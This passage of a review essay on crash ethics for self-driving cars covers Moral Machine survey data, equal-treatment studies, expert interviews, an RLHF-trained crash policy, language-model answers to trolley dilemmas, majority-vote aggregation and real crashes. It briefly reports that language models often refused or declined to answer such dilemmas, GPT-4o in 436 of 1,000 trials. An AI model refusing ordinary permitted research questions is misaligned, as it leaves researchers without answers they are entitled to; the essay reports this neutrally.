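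Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by how similarly their residents answered and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, plus France and some places with French influence.

Preferences for young and high-status characters were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also favoured women and fit characters more than people elsewhere did, but had a weaker preference for humans over pets. All three clusters had a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers and a moderate preference for sparing people who crossed legally.

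Some of these differences correlate with social conditions. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality more strongly favoured high-status characters, and respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

The project's website publishes country scores that are easy to misread. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists four of them for sparing more lives: 0.68 for the United States, 0.53 for Mexico, 0.21 for China and 0.00 for Japan. The scale runs from 0 for the weakest preference among 117 countries to 1 for the strongest. Japan's score therefore places it last among those countries but doesn't mean that its respondents had no preference for sparing more lives.

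The sample was self-selected. Among the visitors who gave their details, only 27 per cent were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data, the direction and order of almost all the effects stayed the same. Reweighting can correct for age, sex, income and education, but not for other traits that made people more likely to visit a website about fatal crashes.

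Awad and colleagues wrote that the public's ethical preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy", and that they did not endorse valuing some people above others. But they thought governments should know what the public thinks, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. They noted that Germany's ban on using age to decide whom to spare conflicts with the public's strong preference for sparing children, and predicted a backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

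### Letting people choose equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore who people are. Bigman and Gray (2020) added this option in three studies, reported in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*.

The first study involved 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each population by age, sex and ethnicity. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned 1,129 of them to a forced choice, for instance between a car that kills men to save women and one that kills women to save men. The other 1,223 could also choose a car that treats the lives of both groups equally. In the forced-choice group, 87.7 per cent chose to save the women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9 per cent chose it for men and women, and about 80 per cent chose it for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to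 every question except one of the eight, which was about saving more or fewer lives.

The second study, with 843 Americans, tested whether people liked the equal option because it didn't mention killing. This time the option said that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Even so, 92.6 per cent chose it for gender, 88.8 per cent for fitness and 84.7 per cent for status. The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law. In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car would have to swerve, and the other also considered age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9 per cent chose the first car.

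In their reply, Awad and colleagues objected that "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds pleasant, but the same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. They noted that the blunter wording in the second study had reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They also argued that visitors who thought age was irrelevant could have ignored it, and that the effect of age would have disappeared if millions had done so.

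Their best evidence was previously unpublished data. After the 13 scenarios, 585,531 users had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. Most still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, the most common choice was equal treatment. The sliders and scenarios clearly conflicted only on status, where people had favoured executives in the scenarios but chose equal treatment on the slider.

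The slider results are not independent of the forced choices, because each slider started at the site's estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices the user had just made. People may therefore have stayed near a position they would not have picked themselves. The objection to Bigman and Gray's wording is fair, but support for equality on gender, fitness and status stayed above 84 per cent even when the option mentioned killing.

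A forced-choice survey shows which way people lean when they have to discriminate, but not whether they want to discriminate at all. Someone who would save a woman over a man when forced to choose may still object to programming cars to do the same. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine survey made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to choose whom to save by race.

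The option of equal treatment is also incomplete. If a man is on one path and a woman on the other, a car that ignores gender still has to hit one of them, and Bigman and Gray's participants didn't say how it should choose. It could stay in its lane or pick at random.

People wanted to save more lives whichever method the researchers used, and they rejected using social status whenever asked about it directly. Public opinion on age remains unsettled because the answer depends on what people are asked, so a government that promised to follow it could get either answer by choosing the question.

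### What the people who build the cars think

Engineers and regulators have far more influence over these cars than visitors to a website do. Milford, Malgir and colleagues interviewed 46 experts, mostly in Western countries, for *All things equal* (2025). Thirty-three had worked directly on developing self-driving cars, ten had worked more generally on AI, automation or traffic control, and three were regulators.

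The interviewers described two crashes to the experts. In one, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. The interviewers said nothing about the pedestrians and asked what the experts would want to know before programming the car. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can either hit it and kill the passenger or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After each answer, the interviewers changed details, such as adding people, making someone younger or pregnant, or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, to see whether the expert's answer would change.

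Thirteen experts kept their view in both cases. Eight changed it in both, six only in the case of the two pedestrians, and two only in the case of the boulder. Eleven wavered without committing, and six avoided the question. One of those six said that if the car can't tell the people apart, it should toss a coin, and that if this happened more than very rarely, the technology should be stopped.

Experts gave five main kinds of reason:

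- **Numbers** mattered to 17 experts, though not always for moral reasons. Some said that a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's, so it is safer to give the group more room.
- **Traffic rules** mattered to ten. One said that roads are for cars and pavements for pedestrians, so the car should hit the boulder however many passengers it carries. Another rejected the whole idea of jaywalking, because it takes public space away from people.
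- **Responsibility** for the risk also mattered to ten. Eight of them refused to change their answer about the boulder, because passengers have chosen to travel by car and the pedestrian has not. One applied this even to children, whose parents had put them in the car.
- **Character** mattered to five, who wanted to know whether a victim was a good person or valuable to society.
- **Protecting the passenger** came first for three, whatever the interviewers changed.

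Adding people to one side, or putting someone on the wrong side of the road, often changed an expert's mind. The responsibility of passengers more often led experts to keep their original answer. The counts can't show which reason is strongest, because each expert heard different follow-up questions. The 46 volunteers also can't represent the industry. But the interviews do show that technical expertise doesn't produce agreement. Five experts would consider a person's character, but German law forbids that, and even a perfect sensor couldn't detect character.

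### Training a car on human judgements

Engineers could train the software directly on people's judgements instead of using survey results. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained this way. It takes over from the normal driving software when braking can't prevent a collision, and either stays on course or swerves left or right.

The researchers wrote 200 crash scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. They worked out the correct action in each scenario under two ethical frameworks. In their utilitarian framework, the correct action is the one that kills or injures the fewest pedestrians. In their Kantian framework, the car always stays on course, on the grounds that swerving into someone uses that person as a means.

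The training used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is also a common way to train chatbots. Two college students or people from a similar background, neither of whom had studied these ethical theories, compared pairs of actions and said which was more ethical. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each action a score *R* that predicted their choices:

probability of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + exp(*R*_B − *R*_A)).

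If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for example, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. The driving program then learned to choose actions with high scores. These scores made up 70 per cent of its reward, and fixed safety rules made up the rest.

The program learned the Kantian rule reliably, but this shows very little because the answer was the same every time. Mbrice and colleagues present this result only as a check that the training worked. Under the utilitarian framework, the program trained with human feedback chose the correct action in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). Without the feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the two raters had rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the program had learned ethics as people practise it.

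The results don't support that conclusion. Always swerving left would have been correct in 100 of the 200 scenarios, but the program trained on feedback never swerved left. No moral outlook forbids swerving left but allows swerving right, so this looks more like a training fault than evidence about heroism. Mbrice and colleagues themselves report that the reward model had overfitted, meaning it had learned accidental patterns in its small set of examples.

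They also admit that two raters can't represent people in general, and that they kept no statistics on how consistently their graders had applied the rules. The study does illustrate a problem with training on feedback. Nobody told the raters to minimise casualties, so a program that copied them perfectly could still fail a test of minimising casualties. Engineers have to decide whether they want the program to copy the raters or minimise casualties before they can say whether the training succeeded.

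### What language models answer

Researchers have also given Moral Machine scenarios to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The models answer written questions in these tests and don't control a car. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of such models on up to 10,000 scenarios each. He calculated the same nine effects for each model as Awad and colleagues had for people, and measured how far the model was from the human average:

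*D* = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²],

where m₁ to m₉ are the model's effects and h₁ to h₉ are the human ones.

Larger models were closer to the human average. Each tenfold increase in the number of adjustable values in a model reduced the distance by about 21 per cent. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially small ones. But size explained only about half of the variation, and Takemoto had to use size estimates for models whose makers keep it secret.

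*D* measures only how closely a model matches the average human answer to a forced choice, so Takemoto is too generous in describing the trend as the emergence of more reliable moral judgement. A model that matched the human average on eight factors but ignored age would have a distance of 0.49. It would comply with the German ban on using age and do what about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants asked for, but it would score worse than a model that copied the visitors' preference for the young. The human average also combines three clusters of countries that disagree about age.

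Earlier tests found less agreement. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested 19 models in more than 100 languages and found that most did not match human preferences closely. The models matched those preferences about equally well in widely used and less common languages.

Models, like people, may decline to choose. During initial tests for *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models often refused to answer Moral Machine dilemmas. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o a trolley question 1,000 times. It answered yes 303 times and no 207 times, declined 436 times, and discussed the problem without committing itself 54 times. Counting only the clear answers gives 59 per cent yes, although fewer than a third of all replies were yes. Under a looser classification, 299 of the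 refusals counted as discussion instead.

Agreement between models isn't strong evidence either. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), all five advanced models' answers were that diverting the trolley from five workers to one is permissible. Thomson, who devised the case, eventually decided it is wrong.

### From "people prefer" to "the car should"

Even a perfect survey would only show what people prefer. To conclude that cars should act on those preferences, we must also assume that the majority is either probably right or entitled to decide.

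The most fully developed proposal comes from Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, who include some of the Moral Machine researchers. They used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million of the site's visitors. Their system works in four steps:

1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of crash outcomes.
2. Learn how much weight each voter gives to features such as the number and age of the victims, so that the system can predict the voter's choice in crashes the voter never saw.
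3. Combine the voters' weights into a single model of society's preferences.
4. In a crash, use the model to predict how society would rank the available options, and choose the winner.

The car would hold this vote only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and no law settled it. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, under their model, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The option with the highest predicted score wins or ties for first under any rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally, and never penalises an option for gaining support. A company therefore couldn't rig the result by choosing among these rules.

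Their main argument is that ethicists have disagreed for centuries, but the car has to do something. If nobody can prove which rule is right, they argue, a decision based on everyone's views is better justified than one a few engineers make in private. They also cite Conitzer and colleagues' suggestion that combining many people's views could cancel out individual moral mistakes.

Combining people's views cancels out their mistakes only if they make different ones. A bias that most people share remains however large the sample is. Visitors to the Moral Machine website favoured sparing executives over homeless people, and this preference was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. The site collected forty million decisions, which makes its estimate of the preference very precise but doesn't make the preference more likely to be right.

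A more persuasive argument is that the public is entitled to decide, because people have to live with these cars and elected governments already trade safety against convenience when they set speed limits. But whether a vote is fair depends on how the system combines people's views. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied what happens when it averages the weights people give to different factors, as Noothigattu and colleagues proposed. They imagined a population divided into a majority and a minority, with everyone in each group holding the same views.

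Under their formula, a minority of 30 per cent wins less than 30 per cent of the disputes. It wins about 26 per cent if the groups disagree about half of all possible crashes, and about 13 per cent if they disagree about five-sixths. The minority does worse still if people misstate their preferences to influence the average, because the majority can exaggerate its views enough to cancel out the minority's. Whenever such voting settles into a stable pattern, the majority wins every dispute.

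A defender of majority rule could reply that majorities are supposed to prevail in a vote. In an ordinary referendum on each disputed crash, the minority would lose every time, whereas averaging honest answers gives it some influence. Feffer and colleagues' result is a good reason not to call averaging a fair compromise, but it doesn't show that majorities have no right to decide.

The subject of the vote matters more. People who lose a vote on the speed limit still have the same protection as everyone else. If a majority votes that homeless people count for less, a self-driving car that has to hit either a homeless man or someone else will hit the homeless man. The majority could only tell him that more people prefer it that way, and he has no reason to accept that. This is the best objection to letting public opinion decide, and it would apply even if every citizen voted honestly.

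It applies less strongly to age. Everyone who lives long enough is both young and old, so a rule that favours the young could in principle give each person more protection early in life and less later on. People who are already old when the cars are introduced would get less protection without having had the earlier benefit.

Noothigattu and colleagues can accept this objection, because their system puts the law first. A parliament could forbid the system from using personal features and let the public decide the rest, such as whether the car should save the larger group, protect pedestrians over passengers, or avoid swerving. No answer to these questions treats anyone as worth less, so a majority has a much better claim to settle them.

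Public opinion helps the law least when a crash would kill the same number of people either way. People in the Moral Machine strongly preferred saving more lives, but only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and staying on course over swerving. If a car must kill either three pedestrians or its three passengers, a parliament that followed these results would be relying on a slight preference for the pedestrians. In the 2016 surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, people also approved of sacrificing passengers but didn't want to buy cars that would do it.

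Feffer and colleagues recommend discussion among the people affected, not just a better way to add up their answers. A click records a preference without the reason for it, so nobody can ask whether the reason is good. Discussion may also change the result. Sixteen of the 46 experts whom Milford and colleagues interviewed changed at least one answer during a single conversation, and they had thought about self-driving cars far more than most voters have.

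## Whether crash dilemmas happen and deserve the attention

Millions of people answered the Moral Machine's questions about cars whose brakes fail in front of a crowd. If such crashes almost never happen, researchers may have studied the wrong question. Some people complain that the companies and officials responsible for self-driving cars ignored crash dilemmas for years, while others say the dilemmas distracted everyone from more common dangers.

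### Who neglected what

The trolley comparison is older than self-driving cars. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls that in 1996 the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance. Its makers had to decide in advance whether it should always rush dying patients to hospital, even if it hit pedestrians. In 2009 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggested that driverless trains might be among the first machines to face trolley cases.

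Research on how cars should crash came later. Hölzer cites a literature review by Poszler, Geisslinger and colleagues (2023), *Applying ethical theories to the decision-making of self-driving vehicles*, which dates the first publication to 2014. Nyholm (2018) writes in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* that the first papers in philosophy and ethics journals also appeared in 2014, and that legal scholars had started a few years earlier.

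The first researchers to write about crash dilemmas had to argue that there was a subject to study. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) answered nine objections to the need for such research. He pointed out that driving at a reasonable speed involves some risk even with perfect sensors and hardware that never fails, because no car can predict exactly what nearby vehicles will do. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk to accept for the car and for the vehicles around it.

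The field then grew quickly. In 2018 Nyholm thought one person could still keep track of nearly all of it. Two years later, *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) found 238 papers on the ethics of self-driving cars, 195 theoretical and 43 empirical. More than half mentioned the trolley problem.

Martinho and colleagues also examined 86 technical and business reports from 29 of the 66 companies that had permits to test self-driving cars in California in June 2020. None of the reports described a trolley case. Several companies admitted that their cars would sometimes crash, and many wrote about testing rare "edge cases" in simulations. Nuro came closest to discussing a dilemma. It said that if a collision was unavoidable, its delivery vehicle could put the safety of people outside before its contents. This choice is easy because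 the vehicle carries only groceries.

This is weak evidence that the industry ignored the problem. Companies write such reports for investors, customers and regulators, and have little reason to tell them whom a car might hit. Regulators did not ignore the problem for long, since Germany's Ethics Commission published its rules on dilemmas in 2017.

The opposite complaint, that trolley cases crowded out better questions, is also hard to prove. The count of papers that mention the trolley problem includes papers that call it irrelevant. The company reports discussed neither trolley cases nor fairness and non-discrimination, which matter in everyday driving, so attention to trolley cases is unlikely to explain that omission.

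### What trolley cases leave out

In 2016, Nyholm and his colleague Jilles Smids wrote one of the first detailed criticisms of the comparison between trolley cases and the problem that carmakers face. Nyholm summarises three differences between the two.

In a trolley case, the philosopher describes the people on each track and asks the reader to ignore everything else. An engineer has to consider whether the road is wet, whether a pedestrian has seen the car, and whether a van is about to pull out. Leaving such facts out makes it easier to examine one principle at a time, but a verdict about the simple case may not hold once they are included.

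Trolley cases also set responsibility aside. When students ask whether pushing a man off a footbridge would land them in prison, Nyholm says, teachers usually tell them to forget about that and decide what would be right. After a real crash, people ask about responsibility immediately. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its test cars hit a bus in February 2016. Tesla denied all responsibility a few months later, when a man died after his car's Autopilot failed to detect a white truck. (Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, so the Tesla was not a self-driving car in the sense used here.)

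Kamm notes that her trolley cases assume everyone at risk is equally innocent, but in traffic one person may have created the danger by driving recklessly. She and the philosopher Antti Kauppinen think that creating the danger can make a person more morally liable to be harmed. Gerdes's duty of care and the responsibility term in the Munich planner reflect similar ideas, though neither came from the trolley literature.

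The last difference is that the person at the switch knows that one man will die or five will, whereas a programmer has to estimate risks for crashes that haven't happened yet. A rule that minimises deaths works just as well with probabilities, because the car can add up expected deaths, but a rule against turning a danger onto a bystander is harder to apply. Few people would let a car swerve into a bystander if that were certain to kill him, but most would presumably let it expose him to a one-in-a-million risk to save five people. Trolley cases don't help us decide how high that risk can be before it becomes unacceptable.

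Nyholm and Smids concluded that the trolley literature is not a particularly good source of guidance on crashes. But Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, think the early papers by Foot and Thomson offer useful ways to distinguish people involved in a danger from people who are not. The German commission relied on that distinction without saying who counts as involved, so careful work on it would have a practical use.

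Nyholm later defended the comparison more modestly. He now thinks it is bound to be useful, because even listing the differences shows what matters in real crashes. That is true, but one could defend almost any bad analogy the same way.

### A car that is never certain

Roff's criticism is about how the software works. In the partially observed Markov decision process from the first section, a car only estimates probabilities about its surroundings and revises them with each sensor reading.

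Suppose a car detects a shape at the side of a dark road and starts with a 10 per cent probability that it is a person. In this invented example, the detector reports "person" for 90 per cent of people and 20 per cent of other objects. After one such report, the probability rises to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3.

If the detector's errors are independent, a second report raises the probability that the detection is correct to 69 per cent, and a third raises it to 91 per cent. The car can slow down slightly after the first report, which barely delays the passenger and gives the sensors time for another reading. It makes many small decisions like this, and its sensors never establish with certainty that it will kill either one person or five.

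Roff adds that the full calculation is often too large for a computer, so engineers simplify it and lose any guarantee that the car will find the best action. She concludes that applying trolley cases to cars is a fallacy as well as a distraction.

The model gives a good reason to expect few dilemmas, because a car that slows down in uncertain situations will usually have room to stop. But it doesn't rule dilemmas out. Suppose a child runs out so close that the car has a 90 per cent chance of hitting her if it brakes in its lane, and a 30 per cent chance of hitting a cyclist if it steers around her. Somebody must still decide how bad each collision would be before the model can rank the two actions.

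Roff also argues that the problem disappears under every moral theory, because someone who cares only about consequences saves the larger number and someone who believes in rights may not kill anyone. The second half of this argument is inadequate, because a car that will hit somebody whatever it does can't obey a rule against hitting people. Foot and Thomson wrote about trolleys largely to find out what people who believe in rights should say about such cases.

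Her argument about priorities is stronger. She cites research that more than 40 per cent of fatal crashes in the United States involve some combination of alcohol, distraction, drugs and fatigue, and infers that self-driving cars could save at least 12,000 lives a year. She also worries that driverless deliveries will serve affluent neighbourhoods and leave poorer ones without fresh food, and that cities will rebuild their streets to suit the cars. One researcher she cites suggested electric fences to keep pedestrians from crossing. These would all affect far more people than crash dilemmas are likely to.

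### Whether the car should simply brake

Many engineers answer that a car in trouble should brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane. The philosopher Rebecca Davnall supports them in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019). She argues that people who describe crashes as dilemmas have overlooked well-established facts about how vehicles move. If a car is working normally but cannot stop in time to avoid hitting something, she says, its best emergency stop is always safer than swerving.

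Simple physics shows where this argument is strongest. A car's tyres have limited grip, which it can use to slow down or to turn. Suppose the grip allows an acceleration *a* of 8 metres per second squared in any direction. A car travelling at *v* metres per second needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, and about 2*v*√(*d*/*a*) metres of road to move sideways by *d* metres and straighten up. The table compares these distances for a sideways move of 2 metres, ignoring the time the car takes to react.

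| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move aside |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 8 m |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 14 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 28 m |

At town speeds, braking is better even if the next lane is empty, because the car needs less distance to stop than to swerve. Above about 58 km/h, swerving takes less distance. If a person is lying 35 metres ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h, the car would hit her at about 52 km/h if it braked in its lane, but would miss her if it swerved. The swerving car would still be moving at almost full speed, though, so a collision with anyone in the next lane would be much worse.

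Braking is therefore a sensible default in cities and wherever the car is unsure what is beside it, as Hölzer also concluded. At higher speeds, the rule sometimes means hitting somebody the car could have missed. Davnall's argument also assumes working brakes, so it doesn't cover the Moral Machine's scenarios, though brake failures are rare.

Himmelreich doubts that dilemmas matter for a different reason. He argues that if a car is going too fast to avoid a crash, it won't have time to make a meaningful choice either. In the example of the person 35 metres ahead, however, the car can no longer stop but can still swerve if it starts within the first 7 metres, or a quarter of a second. That is too short for a human driver but may be long enough for software to make a choice.

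### What Mercedes said

In an interview at the Paris motor show, Christoph von Hugo said that a Mercedes should save the person inside it. *Business Insider* headlined its article "Why Mercedes Plans to Let Its Self-Driving Cars Kill Pedestrians in Dicey Situations". Nyholm reports that, after a public outcry, von Hugo said his remarks had been taken out of context and the company had not decided to program its cars to always put their owners first.

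Surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues had found that people want to buy cars that protect them, so Mercedes might have expected customers to be pleased. Nyholm suggests that the angry people did not expect to own a self-driving Mercedes and, like the survey participants, wanted other people's cars to minimise harm.

Critics of the trolley framing can point out that von Hugo was talking partly about uncertainty, since a car can often be surer of saving its passenger than of saving a stranger. The headline misrepresented this as a plan to kill people. But the question was foreseeable, and a company developing automated cars should have had a considered answer.

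### Why a rare case might still need a rule

Geoff Keeling calls the complaint that trolley cases are unrealistic the "not going to happen" objection. In his 2019 defence of these cases, which Nyholm summarises, Keeling compares them to the ideal gas law in physics. The law describes a simplified gas that doesn't exist, yet it helps physicists understand real ones. Keeling argues that an imaginary crash can likewise show which values should guide a car's programming, however unlikely the crash is.

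Perhaps no car will ever have to choose between hitting a motorcyclist with a helmet and one without, but the formula could treat helmeted riders just as unfairly in ordinary traffic by making a car leave less room beside them. Goodall wants researchers to concentrate on managing risk, but accepts that such thought experiments are useful for testing rules before anyone relies on them.

Keeling's analogy is limited, though, because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law and correct for the difference, but nobody knows how to correct a moral judgement about certain death so that it applies to a 3 per cent risk. The design researcher Nassim JafariNaimi similarly objects that principles which solve experimental cases may not work in real ones. Imaginary crashes are therefore more useful for finding problems with a rule than for proving that it is good.

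Hölzer raises the same problem in his review of a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair. They defend trolley cases as a "laboratory of the mind" and say they aren't interested in situations where death is very unlikely. Hölzer replies that engineers need to know how much moral weight a probability has and how to compare injuries of different severity, and that trolley cases leave out both questions.

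According to Martinho and colleagues, the Moral Machine researchers have a more practical defence. They argue that situations in which a car decides who is at slightly more risk may be rare, but somebody still has to deal with them. Goodall gives the example of a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or steer away and hit the side of the bridge. Like Gerdes, Hübner and White point out that a car will react somehow even if nobody wrote a rule for the crash.

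This shows that a car needs a rule, but not that the rule has to be complicated. "Brake and stay in lane" is a rule, and a carmaker can adopt it without ranking people. The carmaker would still have to defend it when a swerve would have saved someone.

Other critics object to discussing such cases at all. When the novelist Dorothy Allison was asked about a lifeboat that could reach either five people or one, she refused to choose and said the only proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The philosopher Allen Wood thinks her answer was more sensible than what most philosophers say about trolleys. Nyholm uses lifeboats to argue the opposite, comparing a refusal to plan for crashes to leaving the lifeboats off the *Titanic* because the ship is supposedly unsinkable. Allison is right that prevention comes first, but a captain whose ship is already sinking still needs to know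 who should board the lifeboats.

### What happened in Tempe and San Francisco

The best-known crashes give little support to the idea that cars often have to choose between victims. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which found that the car detected Herzberg about six seconds before the collision but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

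The Board's 2019 report found that each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. The software also didn't allow for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. When it finally recognised that a collision was imminent, it waited one second before acting, a delay Uber's engineers had added so that false alarms wouldn't cause sudden braking.

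The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, so six seconds gave it more than 100 metres to stop, and it needed roughly 30. Herzberg was the only person in danger, and an ordinary stop would have saved her. But by building in the one-second delay, Uber's engineers had chosen to accept a greater danger to people in the road in return for fewer unnecessary stops.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Exponent reported in January 2024 that the software had misclassified the collision as an impact on the side of the car. Exponent said an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and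 would not have driven on without checking.

This crash also didn't involve a choice between two people. The car had very little time to react before the first impact, and it moved again because its software got the pedestrian's location wrong. But the second movement followed a rule that someone had written in advance. Pulling over after a minor collision keeps the car from blocking traffic, but it endangers anyone underneath. Engineers could have considered this trade-off without a trolley problem, by asking what the car should do when it is unclear what it has hit. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the dragging.

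In a milder crash in February 2016, Google's test car steered around some sandbags in its lane and into the side of a bus, which its software had predicted would give way. The car was moving at walking pace and nobody was hurt. It moved into the bus's path because of that wrong prediction, not because of a decision that the bus mattered less. Google promised to make its software better at predicting what buses do.

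In January 2026 a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car had braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before it hit her, and that her injuries were minor. The car did what Davnall and Gerdes recommend. For this crash, it is better to ask whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school than to ask whom the car should have spared.

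### What the safety figures can show

Waymo has the longest record of driving without a human at the wheel. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues compared its crashes up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. They also had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, but these were so rare that this estimate is much less certain. Waymo later reported on its website that its cars had about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

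Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, although they published their study in a peer-reviewed journal. They also had to estimate how many human crashes are never reported to the police. Insurance claims partly avoid that problem. In 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re analysed 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Neither study is fully independent of Waymo, but both suggest that its cars are safer than human drivers.

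Injuries to cyclists fell sharply, so Waymo's cars do not seem to have made passengers safer at cyclists' expense overall. If the cars had protected their passengers by crowding cyclists, those injuries should have fallen little or even risen.

Deaths are harder to assess. Chen and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, which found that a fleet might need hundreds of millions of miles, or far more, to prove itself safer than human drivers. At the time, Americans suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as that, its chance of driving *m* hundred million miles without a death would be

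e^(−1.09*m*),

which falls below 5 per cent only when *m* reaches about 2.75. So even a fleet with no deaths at all would need 275 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no more dangerous than human drivers.

If a car faced a real choice between victims once in every 100 million miles, the chance of finding no such case in 56.7 million miles would be about 57 per cent, so a record without one would prove very little. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, and at that rate their cars would face about 30,000 dilemmas annually. If the true rate were one in 10 billion miles, there would be about 300. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and how much attention dilemmas deserve depends heavily on the answer.

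Even 300 dilemmas a year could become important as other crashes become rarer. If each dilemma killed one person, they would account for about 1 per cent of deaths in a country with 30,000 road deaths a year. If self-driving cars then prevented nine-tenths of the other deaths, dilemmas would account for about 9 per cent of those that remained. It makes sense for engineers to work on detection and braking first, as their reports suggest they do, but the case for studying dilemmas gets stronger as that work prevents other crashes.

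More miles alone won't reveal how often dilemmas happen, because crash reports describe what a car hit and not what else it could have done. If a car brakes and injures a pedestrian, it may have had no other option, or its planner may have rejected a swerve that would have endangered a cyclist, and the statistics record the same injury either way. A car can also force a cyclist off the road without touching him, and investigators may never connect the car to his crash.

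The companies hold better evidence in their cars' logs. Regulators could require them to disclose, after every serious crash, which paths the planner evaluated in the last few seconds and how it scored the risk to each person. If planners repeatedly rejected paths that would have shifted the danger to someone else, dilemmas would be more common than the crash reports suggest. If there was hardly ever a second path worth considering, the engineers who say the car should just brake would be right.

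## Whether pandemic policy already makes the choices that machines would make

Nobody knows how often self-driving cars will have to choose between victims, but in 2020 governments and hospitals made choices of that kind in public. Jacob Turner has compared the trade-offs that governments faced in the Covid-19 pandemic with those involved in delegating decisions to AI. Spelled out, the comparison runs as follows:

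1. Officials or engineers set a rule before they know whom it will affect.
2. The rule then applies to large numbers of strangers.
3. Whichever rule they pick, some of those strangers will foreseeably die.
4. Refusing to pick a rule is also a choice, because people then die from whatever happens by default.

If this is right, someone who accepts a lockdown or a ventilator guideline can't object to a car merely because its makers decided in advance whom it would endanger. Danaher also pairs the ventilator decisions of early 2020 with the programming of cars for unavoidable crashes, as his leading examples of a moral dilemma.

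The comparison with pandemic policy is mainly relevant to the first of Turner's two questions, how a machine should choose. It is less relevant to whether a machine should be allowed to choose at all, because people wrote the pandemic rules and mostly applied them too.

### Lives on both sides of a lockdown

In the spring of 2020, most countries closed businesses and told people to stay at home. This slowed the virus but endangered other people. Canca (2020), in *The Pandemic Doesn’t Run on Trolley Tracks*, expects the first victims of an indefinite lockdown to be poor people without savings, people trapped at home with an abuser, and patients who need care for other illnesses. Reopening quickly would instead kill many old and ill people, and some young and healthy ones.

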